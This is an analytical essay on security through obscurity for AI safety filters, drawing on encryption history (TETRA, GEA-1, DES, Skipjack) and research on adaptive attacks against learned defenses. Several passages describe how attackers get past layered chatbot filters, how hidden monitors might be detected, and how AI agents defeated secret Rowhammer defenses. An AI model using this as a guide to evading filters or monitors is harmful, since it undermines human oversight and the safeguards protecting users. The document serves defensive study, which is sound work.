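A company can use a filter without relying on it completely, by running it alongside other safeguards and planning for it to fail sometimes. Security engineers call this *defense in depth*, and AI companies increasingly work this way. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a filter on the user's request, a chatbot trained to refuse, and a filter on the answer. On this view, nobody has to explain the filters, because each one only has to catch some of the attacks that the other layers miss.

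### How much extra layers help

Suppose a company runs three filters and each misses 10% of attacks. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all three. If the filters fail independently, getting past one does not change the odds of getting past the next, and the share of attacks that succeed is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three filters miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the second and third filters add nothing.

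Real filters probably fall in between, but even a small overlap lets many more attacks through. Suppose 1% of attacks use a disguise that gets past all three filters, and the filters fail independently on the rest. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but about 1.07% of attacks now get through, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if the filters were fully independent. Adding more filters with the same weakness can't bring this below 1%.

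The layers' failures probably overlap somewhat, because learned models tend to share errors. McKenzie and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, found that attackers who plan for the layers can get past all of them, so it isn't safe to assume that layers fail independently. Companies can reduce the overlap by combining different kinds of safeguard, as Anthropic did with its probe and classifier. A limit on how many messages each account can send probably has even less in common with a filter.

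Extra filters also block more harmless messages. If each of three filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and any one of them can block a message, together they could block almost 3% of harmless messages.

The protection also depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten attempts, the chance is about 1%. A company that closes accounts after ten flagged messages therefore gets much more protection from the same filters, though attackers can get around the limit by opening new accounts.

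### Anderson's model of secrecy

A company can add secrecy as another layer by describing its filter in general terms but keeping the weights, training examples and thresholds to itself. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the filter would still work if the details leaked. Secrecy then only delays attackers, and it is unclear for how long.

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proposed an answer in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. He started from a model that engineers use to predict how testing makes software more reliable. Each bug i has some small probability Eᵢ of causing a failure in a random test, so the chance that nobody has found it after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the common bugs first and the rare ones much later. In a program with many bugs, the probability E that the next test causes a failure is roughly

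E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times as reliable.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If testers had the code and attackers do not, an attacker's chance per attempt falls to K/(λt). But if the testers also worked without the code, their t tests achieved only as much as t/λ tests with it, and the two effects cancel:

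E ≈ K/(λ × t/λ) = K/t

For example, suppose λ is 5 and testers with the code work for 10,000 hours. An attacker with the code would then need about 10,000 hours to find a flaw, and an attacker without it would need about 50,000. If the testers had worked those 10,000 hours without the code, they would have removed only the bugs that 2,000 hours of testing with the code would find. An attacker without the code would then need five times 2,000 hours, or about 10,000. So openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

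Anderson's result depends on several conditions, and he did not conclude from it that openness never matters. He listed the conditions in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. There must be enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and follow the same distribution, people must discover them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it.

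A learned filter probably has enough blind spots for the statistics, but the other conditions look doubtful:

- **Independence.** The discovery of one universal jailbreak can expose a large group of failures.
- **Random discovery.** Attackers concentrate on whatever seems promising. Anderson noted that hostile testers often find far more than testers whom the vendor pays.
- **Immediate repair.** A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but retraining a filter may not remove the blind spot.

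Secrecy may therefore help a company that runs a learned filter more than the model suggests. Outside reviewers gain less from unexplained weights than from source code, but the weights help anyone who searches for weak points by computer. The company can use them to run such searches, while attackers have to work without them, so attackers' chances fall by the full factor of λ. Anderson expected such an advantage to fade for popular software, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the code soon do far more testing than a few dozen insiders.

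He also described a problem that secrecy cannot solve, using a hypothetical program with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, with only a 0.1% chance that they include the one the attacker used. If a learned filter has a huge number of rare blind spots, its owner is in the same position as the defender and has good reason to put other safeguards behind it.

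The formula describes the long run, but secrecy can matter more in the short run. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anybody can check public source code for the flaw, but they have to experiment to learn whether a closed product has it. The vendor can use the time this takes to prepare a fix.

### What attackers learn from trying

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, asked when such a delay is likely to last. His example, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), is a pit that a homeowner covers with leaves to catch trespassers. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but later ones will walk around it if they saw or heard about the fall. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it and cannot share what they learn.

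Most computer attacks are very different from that. Swire reported that the US military counted more than 10,000 attacks on its computers a month. Attackers can also practice on their own copies of common software, so a hidden trap that ruins one copy does them little harm. Llama Prompt Guard has this problem because anyone can download it and test messages against it in private. A company that runs a filter on its own servers can at least see every attempt and limit the number.

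Swire developed these ideas in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes. He asked how much any disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In what he called the Open Source case, disclosure helps mainly defenders, because outsiders suggest improvements and attackers learn little that is new to them. In the Military case, it helps mainly attackers. It helps both sides in the Information Sharing case and neither in the Public Domain case, where the information is already easy to find.

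According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders most when many separate people use a system, nobody can warn the friendly users without also informing the hostile ones, and nobody can order users to install a fix. A filter that thousands of developers download meets these conditions. A filter that one company runs for its own chatbot is closer to Swire's Military case, because the company can update it without telling anyone.

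Swire also distinguished the pit from a hidden camera. A trespasser who discovers the pit knows where it is, but can walk past the camera many times without noticing it. A filter that blocks messages is like the pit, because the attacker sees the refusal and can try different wording. A monitor that silently marks conversations for staff to review is more like the camera. Hiding how the monitor works should delay attackers longer than hiding how the filter works, provided the company does not react so quickly that attackers can work out which message exposed them.

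The security writer Adam Shostack objected in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that defenders will struggle to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. If they guess too low, they will think they have weeks before attackers get through when they do not. Swire agreed in a comment that this is often hard to estimate. It is presumably harder for a company with an unexplained filter, because the company does not know what there is to learn.

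### Measuring the value of a secret

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum measured how much it helps to keep secret whether an image classifier has a defense. They ran nine published attacks against classifiers for two standard image sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 models in all. Some models had defenses, such as training to resist altered images. The attacker could not examine the target model, so they altered images to fool a stand-in model and hoped the same images would fool the target.

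Attackers generally did better when the stand-in matched the target. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended stand-in raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack with a defended stand-in raised it by 17.19. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target is defended.

Fenaux and colleagues then compared two games. In one, the attacker and defender choose their models without seeing each other's choice. In the other, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. They measured the harm from disclosure as the difference in the attacker's success between the two games.

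For one attack on ImageNet, the error rates were as follows:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| **Stand-in undefended** | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| **Stand-in defended** | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to announce a choice, it should be a defended model. The attacker then uses a defended stand-in and causes errors on 36.41% of images. If the choice is secret, the defender does slightly better by using an undefended model at random 21.53% of the time. The attacker can no longer match the target reliably, and the expected error rate is 36.07% whichever stand-in they use, 0.34 percentage points lower than when the choice is announced.

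Disclosure harmed the defender in 11 of 18 cases (nine attacks on each of two image collections), by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure did not harm the defender on CIFAR-10 but did so by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These effects are small, although Fenaux and colleagues note that the attacker learns only one fact and suspect that defenders with more options could gain more from secrecy. The design could not have shown a benefit from openness, because defenders who announced their choice could not randomize and no outsider ever reported a flaw for them to fix. The benefit of secrecy also came entirely from sometimes running an undefended model. A company that screens for chemical weapons is unlikely to turn off its filter for a fifth of its users to make its defenses harder to predict.

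Keeping other information secret may help more. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, found that attackers did much worse without the training data or similar data. A company that generates its own training examples can keep them private, though attackers may be able to generate similar ones.

### Giving a learned defense a key

Ideally, the company could replace the secret if it leaked. Some chatbot defenses rely on a hidden prompt for this reason, and researchers have tried giving image classifiers a secret key.

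Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) shuffled the pixels of every image with a secret key and trained a classifier on the results (*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*). Attackers could know the whole design except the key. In tests on handwritten digits, attacks that made an ordinary classifier mislabel 92 to 100% of images made the keyed one mislabel only 9 to 18%. The error rate on unaltered digits rose from 1% to at most 3%. The key was far too long to guess, and Taran and colleagues argued that attackers also could not train a way around it, because they could not see the shuffled images.

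*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed a related defense and reported that it withstood adaptive attacks. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022), Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind reduced its accuracy under attack to 0% without knowing the key. They had the classifier's weights, but the defense was supposed to withstand attackers who had them. Taran and colleagues had assumed that attackers could not see inside the system, so the result does not directly refute their experiment.

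Rusu and colleagues also built their own keyed defense, which they did not claim was robust. They tried 100,000 random keys, and the best gave 57% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 93% for the correct key, so guessing the key was little use. But attacks that bypassed the key reduced accuracy to 35% under one limit on how much an attacker could change an image, and to 61% under another.

An attacker can fool a keyed classifier without the key, or even a good guess at it, by finding an image that the classifier gets wrong. This differs from AES encryption, where there is no known practical way to read a message without the key.

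In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) accepted that adaptive attacks defeat the earlier design and proposed one that switches at random between several keys. Adaptive attacks against the new design succeeded on about 7 to 15% of the images tested, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 80% to 72%, and they said the defense needed more testing. They also assumed that attackers could not see the parts of the model trained for each key, so those parts had to be kept secret along with the keys.

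Using several keys can limit the damage if one leaks. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) combined four keyed models, and accuracy under attack stayed high when the attacker knew one of the keys. But researchers still cannot guarantee that a key will protect a model. *SpanKey* (2026), which uses a secret to control who can use a model, disclaims cryptographic guarantees and discusses how someone with the weights could bypass the secret.

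*Security by Obscurity*, a post on Princeton's CITP Blog, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys in different places, so one leak does limited damage, and they can calculate how hard a random key is to guess. Keyed classifiers have the first advantage to some extent. The second does not help much when attackers can bypass the key, because nobody knows how to calculate how hard that is.

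### When people start to rely on the extra layer

Critics worry that people will forget that a layer was only meant to be extra. For about 20 years, banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. Anderson says the design was fairly obscure and few people outside the payment industry paid attention to it. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors became largely ineffective. Before that, the banks could easily have mistaken a lack of attention for strong security.

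An AI company could make the same mistake gradually. If a filter seems to work for months, managers may spend less on the other safeguards. They may still call the filter one layer of several, even though the company's decisions now depend on it.

Defenders of layered safeguards can reply that this is a reason to plan carefully rather than to remove the filter. The company can check whether it relies on the filter by asking whether it would still release the model with only the other safeguards. If it would, the filter is an extra and does not need an explanation. Otherwise, the company should demand as much evidence for the filter as for any main safeguard.

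I think this reply works for a single filter, but it is harder to apply to a whole chatbot.

The refusal training, filters and probes are all learned, so a company that used only safeguards it could explain would have little more than account limits, identity checks and staff who review conversations. If those are not enough, a company is relying on its unexplained safeguards as a group. McKenzie and colleagues recommend testing safeguards together, with attacks designed to get through several layers.

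## What happened to encryption whose design was kept secret

A company that keeps a filter's design secret hopes to delay attackers, but it also stops customers from checking what they have bought. The history of encryption gives some idea of how large both effects are, because several widely used ciphers stayed secret for years before outsiders obtained and studied them.

### The TETRA radio ciphers

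TETRA is a European radio standard from the 1990s. Police forces, ambulance services, prisons and armies use it for walkie-talkies and car radios, and utilities use it to control pipelines, power networks and water systems remotely. ETSI (2023), the standards body that created TETRA, counted more than 120 countries with dedicated networks. The European Parliament and Commission also have a TETRA network, and Brian Murgatroyd, the chair of ETSI's TETRA committee, called a security failure there "unthinkable".

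ETSI published most of the standard but kept the cryptography secret, including four ciphers called TEA1 to TEA4. It approved TEA1 for general use worldwide, TEA2 for emergency services in Europe and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA4 was also for general use, but hardly anyone adopted it. Manufacturers could see a cipher only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement and protected their radios against reverse engineering.

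The designs stayed secret for more than two decades, until Meijer and colleagues at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue recovered the encryption algorithms TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 from an ordinary Motorola radio. They told the Dutch government's cybersecurity center in December 2021 and published in 2023, after giving manufacturers time to prepare fixes. They reported five vulnerabilities and rated two critical.

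One of the critical vulnerabilities was in TEA1. Its key is 80 bits long, but the cipher compresses the key to 32 bits before using it, so an eavesdropper only has to search the compressed keys:

- 80 bits: 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible keys
- 32 bits: 2³², or about 4.3 billion possible keys

TEA1 therefore has about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) times fewer keys than its users had reason to expect. Meijer and colleagues tried all 4.3 billion keys in about 52 seconds on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the card would need about 460 million years to try every 80-bit key.

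Newer hardware is faster, but an 80-bit key is still very hard to find by brute force. Tezcan and Leander (2025), in *GPU Assisted Brute Force Cryptanalysis of GPRS, GSM, RFID, and TETRA*, estimated that trying every full-length TETRA key within a year would take about 1.36 million high-end graphics cards. If TEA1 keys could be tested at the same speed, one of those cards could try them all in less than a fifth of a second.

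### Who knew about the short key

TEA1's designers knew about its key reduction. According to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*, the Dutch company Philips Crypto developed the cipher in 1996 and 1997 as a consultant to ETSI's group of cryptographers, and only other members of the group evaluated it. One of the developers told the museum that the cipher needed the reduction to get export approval. The reduction was in the specification and visible to anyone who read the code.

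Radio manufacturers also knew about the reduction. But Murgatroyd told Zero Day that the ETSI project that requested the ciphers did not know about it until it received them. The public description mentioned only an 80-bit key. When the interviewer asked why nobody had told customers the real figure, Murgatroyd said the algorithms were private.

An electricity company could not have switched to TEA2, because ETSI reserved that cipher for European public safety organizations. But if the company had known that its own cipher's key was effectively 32 bits long, it could have added a second layer of encryption or kept its most sensitive commands off the radio.

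Some people outside the industry obtained the cipher despite the secrecy. After Meijer and colleagues extracted it, they learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had already received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum researchers had found the same weakness but did not intend to publish it. Meijer and colleagues think hostile governments probably had the specification as well. The weakness took two decades to become public, but some attackers may have found it much sooner.

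### What else the secrecy hid

The other critical flaw is in how radios and base stations communicate, so it affects all the TETRA ciphers. ETSI had already published that part of the standard, so researchers could have found the flaw without seeing any cipher. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged people from studying TETRA at all, including the published parts. The equipment was also hard to obtain, so suspected flaws were difficult to test.

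Some flaws could be found only with the secret designs. TETRA encrypts the identity of the radio that a message is for, so that eavesdroppers cannot tell who is receiving it. This relies on HURDLE, a cipher designed by a team of cryptographers at Royal Holloway, according to REF's *Design of a block cipher used in TETRA secure radio*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research. Meijer and colleagues did not break HURDLE itself, but they found that TETRA used it in a way that wasted much of its strength, and they could recover the identities. Nobody could have found this flaw without the algorithm for encrypting identities, although Murgatroyd said that the flaws outside TEA1 had "nothing to do with the algorithms". Secrecy probably did delay attackers in this case, but it equally delayed anyone who might have fixed the problem.

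The delay also made repairs harder, because there would have been far fewer radios to change in the 1990s. Nobody can strengthen TEA1 without making new radios incompatible with old ones. A network that moves to another cipher has to replace or update every radio, with no secure transition period. Meijer and colleagues expect this to be impossible for many networks.

### ETSI's defense

ETSI denied that TEA1 had a backdoor. It had specified TETRA's security together with national security agencies, and export rules determined how strong the encryption could be. It knew of no attacks on working networks, and it pointed out that the researchers had found no weaknesses in TEA2 or TEA3.

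Murgatroyd added that ETSI would have preferred the strongest possible key but could not have exported it. In his view, the TETRA ciphers only protect messages up to a certain level, and organizations that need more should also use end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from sender to recipient. British users of TEA2 do this. He thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, and that customers should have realized three different ciphers would not be equally secure. He also defended obscurity as "a way of maintaining security".

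The export rules explain why the key was short, but not why customers were left to think it was long. Alich, Askeland and colleagues note in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that ETSI could have complied by openly giving TEA1 a 32-bit key. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none occurred, because someone can listen to radio traffic without leaving a trace. Murgatroyd accepted that an intelligence agency would not tell ETSI if it was listening.

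He was probably also wrong about the 1990s. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, used about 250 of the university's computers to find a 40-bit key for a different cipher in three and a half hours. There are 256 times fewer 32-bit keys, so the same computers could have tried them all in about a minute if the ciphers ran at similar speeds. Schneier (2023), in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied to ETSI that encryption weakened in this way is "the very definition of a backdoor".

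End-to-end encryption, the recommended remedy, had a similar problem. In 2025 Midnight Blue reported on one such product for radios made by Sepura. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* says that these products are meant for users like secret services and special forces, and that non-disclosure agreements had prevented public scrutiny of them. The product Midnight Blue examined starts with a 128-bit key and compresses it to 56 bits, which leaves 2⁷² times fewer possible keys. According to a report quoted in Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025), it was unclear who uses this version or whether they know about the weakness. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* counted six new flaws in all.

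### What outsiders learned after publication

ETSI had meanwhile created three replacement ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7. In July 2023, Murgatroyd said that these would stay secret too because governments had strongly recommended it (Zetter, *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*). But that October, his committee agreed to publish all seven ciphers. ETSI (2023) explained that public scrutiny lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is widely used, and gave AES as an example. The old ciphers are now public in ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2025).

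Meijer and colleagues had warned TEA1 users not to move to TEA4 before anyone had examined it, and publication soon confirmed their suspicion that it was weak. According to Alich and colleagues, TEA4's 80-bit key provides only 56 bits of security. TEA7, one of the replacements, takes a 192-bit key but also provides only 56 bits of security.

Another suspicion, about TEA3, turned out to be weaker than it looked. TEA3 uses a table that replaces each of the 256 possible values of a byte with another value. Each value would normally appear exactly once in such a table, but in TEA3 one appears twice and another is missing. A cryptographer told Zero Day that this "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected someone to publish an attack within a year. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who told him it was not a weakness. The interviewer replied that government cryptographers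 would say that anyway. As long as the cipher was secret, the public had no way to tell who was right.

Alich and colleagues then carried out the first in-depth public study of TEA3 and found no practical attack. They did find another oddity in the part of the cipher that processes the key. It splits into two halves, so its output repeats after roughly 2⁴⁰ steps instead of the 2⁸⁰ that a better design would allow. They used this to devise an attack that would beat the standard methods for about 75% of keys, but only if a number that changes with each transmission were at least 32 bits long. In TEA3 it is 29 bits, and they suggest this may be why the designers chose such an awkward length. They estimated that a more general attack, which they place somewhere between academic and practical, would need about €80 million of equipment.

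They still recommend AES, which has a longer key and has been studied much more. But public evidence now supports the British cryptographers' assurance, and anyone who doubts it can check the calculations.

### Other ciphers that stayed secret

Three other secret designs had similar histories. Phone networks used A5/1 to encrypt calls and GEA-1 to encrypt early mobile internet traffic. MIFARE Classic is a chip card that millions of people have used to pay fares and open doors.

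| | Years secret | How outsiders obtained it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A5/1** (1987) | 7 until an outline came out, 12 until the full design did | A leak, then reverse engineering | By 2000, researchers could break it on a PC |
| **MIFARE Classic** (1994) | About 13 | Reverse engineering | A 48-bit key and a weak cipher, so people could copy cards |
| **GEA-1** (1998) | 13 until partial details came out, 23 until the full design did | Reverse engineering, then an anonymous source | A 64-bit key worth only 40 bits |
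| **TEA1** (1996–97) | About 26 | Reverse engineering | An 80-bit key worth only 32 bits |

GEA-1's designers seem to have hidden its weakness even from people who could read the design. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) found that two of the cipher's three parts always start in one of 2⁴⁰ combined states, although a cipher like this should have close to 2⁶⁴. The researchers then made a million random variants of the cipher, and none came close to being as weak. They concluded that the weakness was probably deliberate.

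ETSI's cryptographers had designed GEA-1 too, and export rules again restricted them. Six organizations spent a total of 429 working days on the design process. The evaluation team concluded that countries could export the cipher and that it gave "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping". The team may have been sincere about the security if it meant adequate for ordinary mobile phone users under the export rules. But customers could not tell what the team meant by "adequate", so they had no way to dispute the conclusion.

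We can't conclude from these cases that most secret ciphers are weak, because people mainly hear about a secret cipher after someone has exposed it, and a broken one gets more attention than one that held up. Governments also use ciphers that have never been published, and outsiders cannot know how good those are. The cases also don't show that secrecy made the designers careless. Export rules required TEA1's designers to make it weak, and the same is probably true of GEA-1. An open process would not have changed those rules, but customers would have known the ciphers were weak.

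### Cases that point the other way

Skipjack was a secret cipher that held up well. The US National Security Agency designed it for the Clipper chip, a phone-encryption chip that the government announced in 1993. Because many people distrusted a secret government cipher, officials let five outside cryptographers examine it. The cryptographers reported that summer that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut to breaking it, and that its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.

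The government published Skipjack in 1998, and nobody has broken the full cipher. Tezcan and Leander report that NIST has since removed Skipjack from its standards because of its 80-bit key, but the key length was public from the beginning.

A closed panel can therefore reach the right answer, but this one's public report did not tell users that the cipher's safety margin was thin. Outsiders showed this within months of the cipher's publication, when they found an attack that broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling faster than trying every key. The attack did not threaten anyone's messages. As with TETRA, the best-known flaw in the Clipper system was outside the cipher. The government planned to hold copies of everyone's keys so that it could listen to calls with legal permission, but in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around this arrangement.

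The design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, was public, but the reasons behind it were secret. IBM developed it with advice from the NSA. Its eight tables of numbers looked arbitrary, and nobody would explain how the designers had chosen them, so critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

The tables turned out to make DES stronger. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it much better than it would have with random tables. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that the team had known about the method since 1974 and chosen the tables to resist it. They had kept it secret because it would also have worked against other ciphers.

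People who used DES without understanding its tables were therefore better off than people who substituted their own tables. This is the strongest argument from cryptography for trusting something that outsiders cannot explain. But its designers had a good reason for every table, and users were relying on the designers' competence and honesty.

The main weakness of DES was the length of its key, which was publicly known to be 56 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. DES users therefore had two decades of warning, which TEA1 users did not get because its design was secret.

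SIKE, a proposed quantum-resistant encryption method that was broken along with SIDH in 2022, shows the risk of relying too much on openness. Its design was public, and it had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition for such methods when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem that had been available since 1997, but nobody had connected it to SIKE.

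Researchers found the flaw in SIKE before NIST had approved it as a standard, when few products depended on it. If someone had discovered the same flaw in a secret cipher after 25 years of use, the owners would have had to replace millions of devices. Publication still did not make SIKE secure, or even reveal the flaw quickly.

### Closed review and open competition

NIST's competition for AES worked very differently from the reviews of GEA-1 and TEA1. Rival teams had a strong incentive to find faults in each other's ciphers, since doing so could build their reputations. At the first conference, in 1998, cryptographers in the audience found a weakness in MAGENTA, a candidate from Deutsche Telekom, soon after its presentation. NIST announced five finalists in 1999 and published its reasons for choosing among them.

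People who review secret designs may be as skilled as those who review public ones, but their employers or clients often want a particular answer. ETSI's reviewers were judging the work of their own group, and Murgatroyd says some of the group's members at the time came from governments, which also set the export rules. Even if such reviewers find a problem, customers may never hear about it. TEA1's reviewers, for example, could see the 32-bit key in the specification.

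A closed review can still be better than none, as Skipjack shows. TETRA's would have been more useful if independent reviewers had been free to publish their findings, even if the designs stayed secret. When the interviewer from Zero Day proposed this, Murgatroyd said he saw nothing wrong with it as long as the reviewers did not release the algorithms.

### AI agents and secret memory defenses

The designs of A5/1, MIFARE Classic, GEA-1 and TEA1 became public because skilled people spent a long time reverse-engineering them or somebody leaked them. AI agents may now make reverse engineering much easier. The best evidence so far comes from computer memory, where activity in some cells can flip bits in nearby ones. Attackers can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to corrupt data. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues complained in *Stop! Hammer time* that memory manufacturers claimed their defenses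 prevented Rowhammer but disclosed little about them, and that outsiders had bypassed them anyway.

In *AI Agents Can Defeat Security by Obscurity for Rowhammer Defenses* (2026), Saroiu, Wolman and colleagues tested at Microsoft whether keeping a design secret still helps. They gave AI agents full, partial or no information about seven Rowhammer defenses. The agents had to cause errors in memory, force a defense to do as much extra work as possible, or make the computer wait for its memory as long as possible. They succeeded no matter how much information the researchers withheld. Saroiu and colleagues concluded that engineers should not count a secret design as a layer of defense.

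But the experiment used deliberately underprovisioned defenses, which have fewer resources than they need to be secure. Agents that can beat a weak defense without knowing its design might still need the design to beat a strong one. The experiment therefore shows that secrecy could not make a weak defense secure, but it is weaker evidence about how long secrecy would delay an attack on a strong one.

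Engineers can also build memory defenses that do not need secrecy. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) examines Sigries, a Rowhammer defense already in use, and assumes that attackers know its algorithm and all its settings. The paper proposes a replacement, designed under the same assumption, that guarantees protection without relying on chance and needs less than two-thirds of the storage. So at least in this field, defending against a well-informed attacker does not have to require more resources.

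### How far the comparison with learned safeguards goes

A business that buys access to a secret chatbot filter is in much the same position as a TETRA customer. It cannot inspect the filter, and it lacks information the vendor has, such as how often the filter failed in internal tests and which kinds of message it handled badly. The vendor could disclose this without publishing the filter, just as ETSI could have disclosed that TEA1's effective key length was 32 bits without publishing the algorithm. Outside reviewers could also attack the filter in private, as long as the vendor lets them publish the results.

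How long a cipher stayed secret is a poor guide to how long a filter will. TETRA's ciphers were inside millions of radios that anyone could buy and take apart, while many filters run only on a company's own servers. However, anyone can send messages to such a filter and learn from which ones it blocks. If something goes wrong, the company can replace the filter within days, but TETRA's owners could not replace their radios that quickly.

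TEA1 and an AI filter are no longer comparable once somebody obtains the design. Outsiders who read TEA1's code could see that it shortened the key to 32 bits, and they could calculate exactly how much this weakened the encryption for everyone who used it. Outsiders who obtain a filter's weights can search for messages that get past it, but nothing in the weights corresponds to a line of code that shortens a key.

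Odd details are also less informative in a learned model. The tables in DES and the 29-bit number in TEA3 looked strange, but people had chosen them, so it made sense to ask why. Coppersmith explained the DES tables after 17 years, and Alich and colleagues worked out a plausible reason for the TEA3 number by themselves. An engineer asked why a weight in a learned filter has its value can say only that training produced it.

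A closed panel could check less about a learned filter than about a cipher. The five cryptographers who reviewed Skipjack could study its structure and ask the NSA how it had tested the design. A similar panel for a learned filter could check the training data and read the test results, but there would be no designer's reasoning to review. Most of its confidence would have to come from attacking the filter and seeing what got through.

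## How learned defenses fare against attackers who adapt to them

Researchers have published attacks on learned defenses for about a decade. Most of the early work was on adversarial examples for image classifiers, usually pictures altered too slightly for people to notice. Attackers usually understand the classifier no better than its designers do, so these studies help show whether this lack of understanding slows attackers down.

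### Ten detectors in 2017

Attempts to make classifiers label altered images correctly had mostly failed by 2017, so some researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who did not know a detector existed, one who knew everything about the detector, and one who knew its type and training method but did not have the trained detector.

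All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Even against an attacker who did not know about them, six were much less effective than their designers had believed. One detector caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version of it that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

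The partly informed attacker, who can't see the trained weights, is the most relevant to secrecy. In one test on handwritten digits, hiding the weights gave the defender almost no protection. This attacker succeeded 98% of the time, exactly as often as against a classifier with no defense, and the changes to the images had to be only 4% larger.

The detector that did best added randomness to the classifier. On color photographs, attackers had to make changes about five times as large, although people still could not see them. The detector caught 60% of the images altered in Carlini and Wagner's first attack. They worked out why the attack had failed, revised it and succeeded 98% of the time. Understanding a defense can therefore help an attacker a great deal. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the defense was fairly strong.

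Understanding also helped them judge a detector that did well on handwritten digits. The border pixels in those images are almost always blank, and attacks happened to change them. The detector relied on this quirk of the dataset, much as the pneumonia model had learned to recognize an X-ray machine. On color photographs, it could not tell altered images from ordinary ones.

### Defenses that hid the signal

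Testers usually look for a classifier's mistakes by using its *gradient* to choose the small changes to an image that are most likely to produce a wrong answer. The gradient is a set of numbers that shows how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. If the gradient is useless, the standard tests find very few mistakes, even if the classifier makes as many as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defenses accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had said that their defenses would withstand attackers with white-box access. In some of the seven, the gradient was missing or wrong, and in others it varied at random or became too large or too small to use. Some designers had done this on purpose and others by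 accident. Athalye and colleagues worked around these gradients, defeating six of the defenses completely and one partially.

This is the closest known case of a learned defense that relied on obscurity. Attackers could see the design and every weight, but the classifier's mistakes were hard to find. The protection disappeared once somebody found another way to search for them. TEA1's designers knew that its key was short, whereas these designers wrongly believed that their defense worked, as did everyone else.

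One team had combined a new way of representing pixels with training on attacks, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Training on attacks without the new representation gave about 50%, so the new representation had weakened the classifier. Another team had dismissed a more thorough attack as "computationally impossible". When Athalye and colleagues carried one out, accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

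The designers' own tests showed that the 80% figure was too high. It came from a white-box test, in which the attacker can see the model's weights, but images that fooled a different model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot, so the white-box test must have missed some effective attacks. A company can make the same comparison for a filter it cannot explain.

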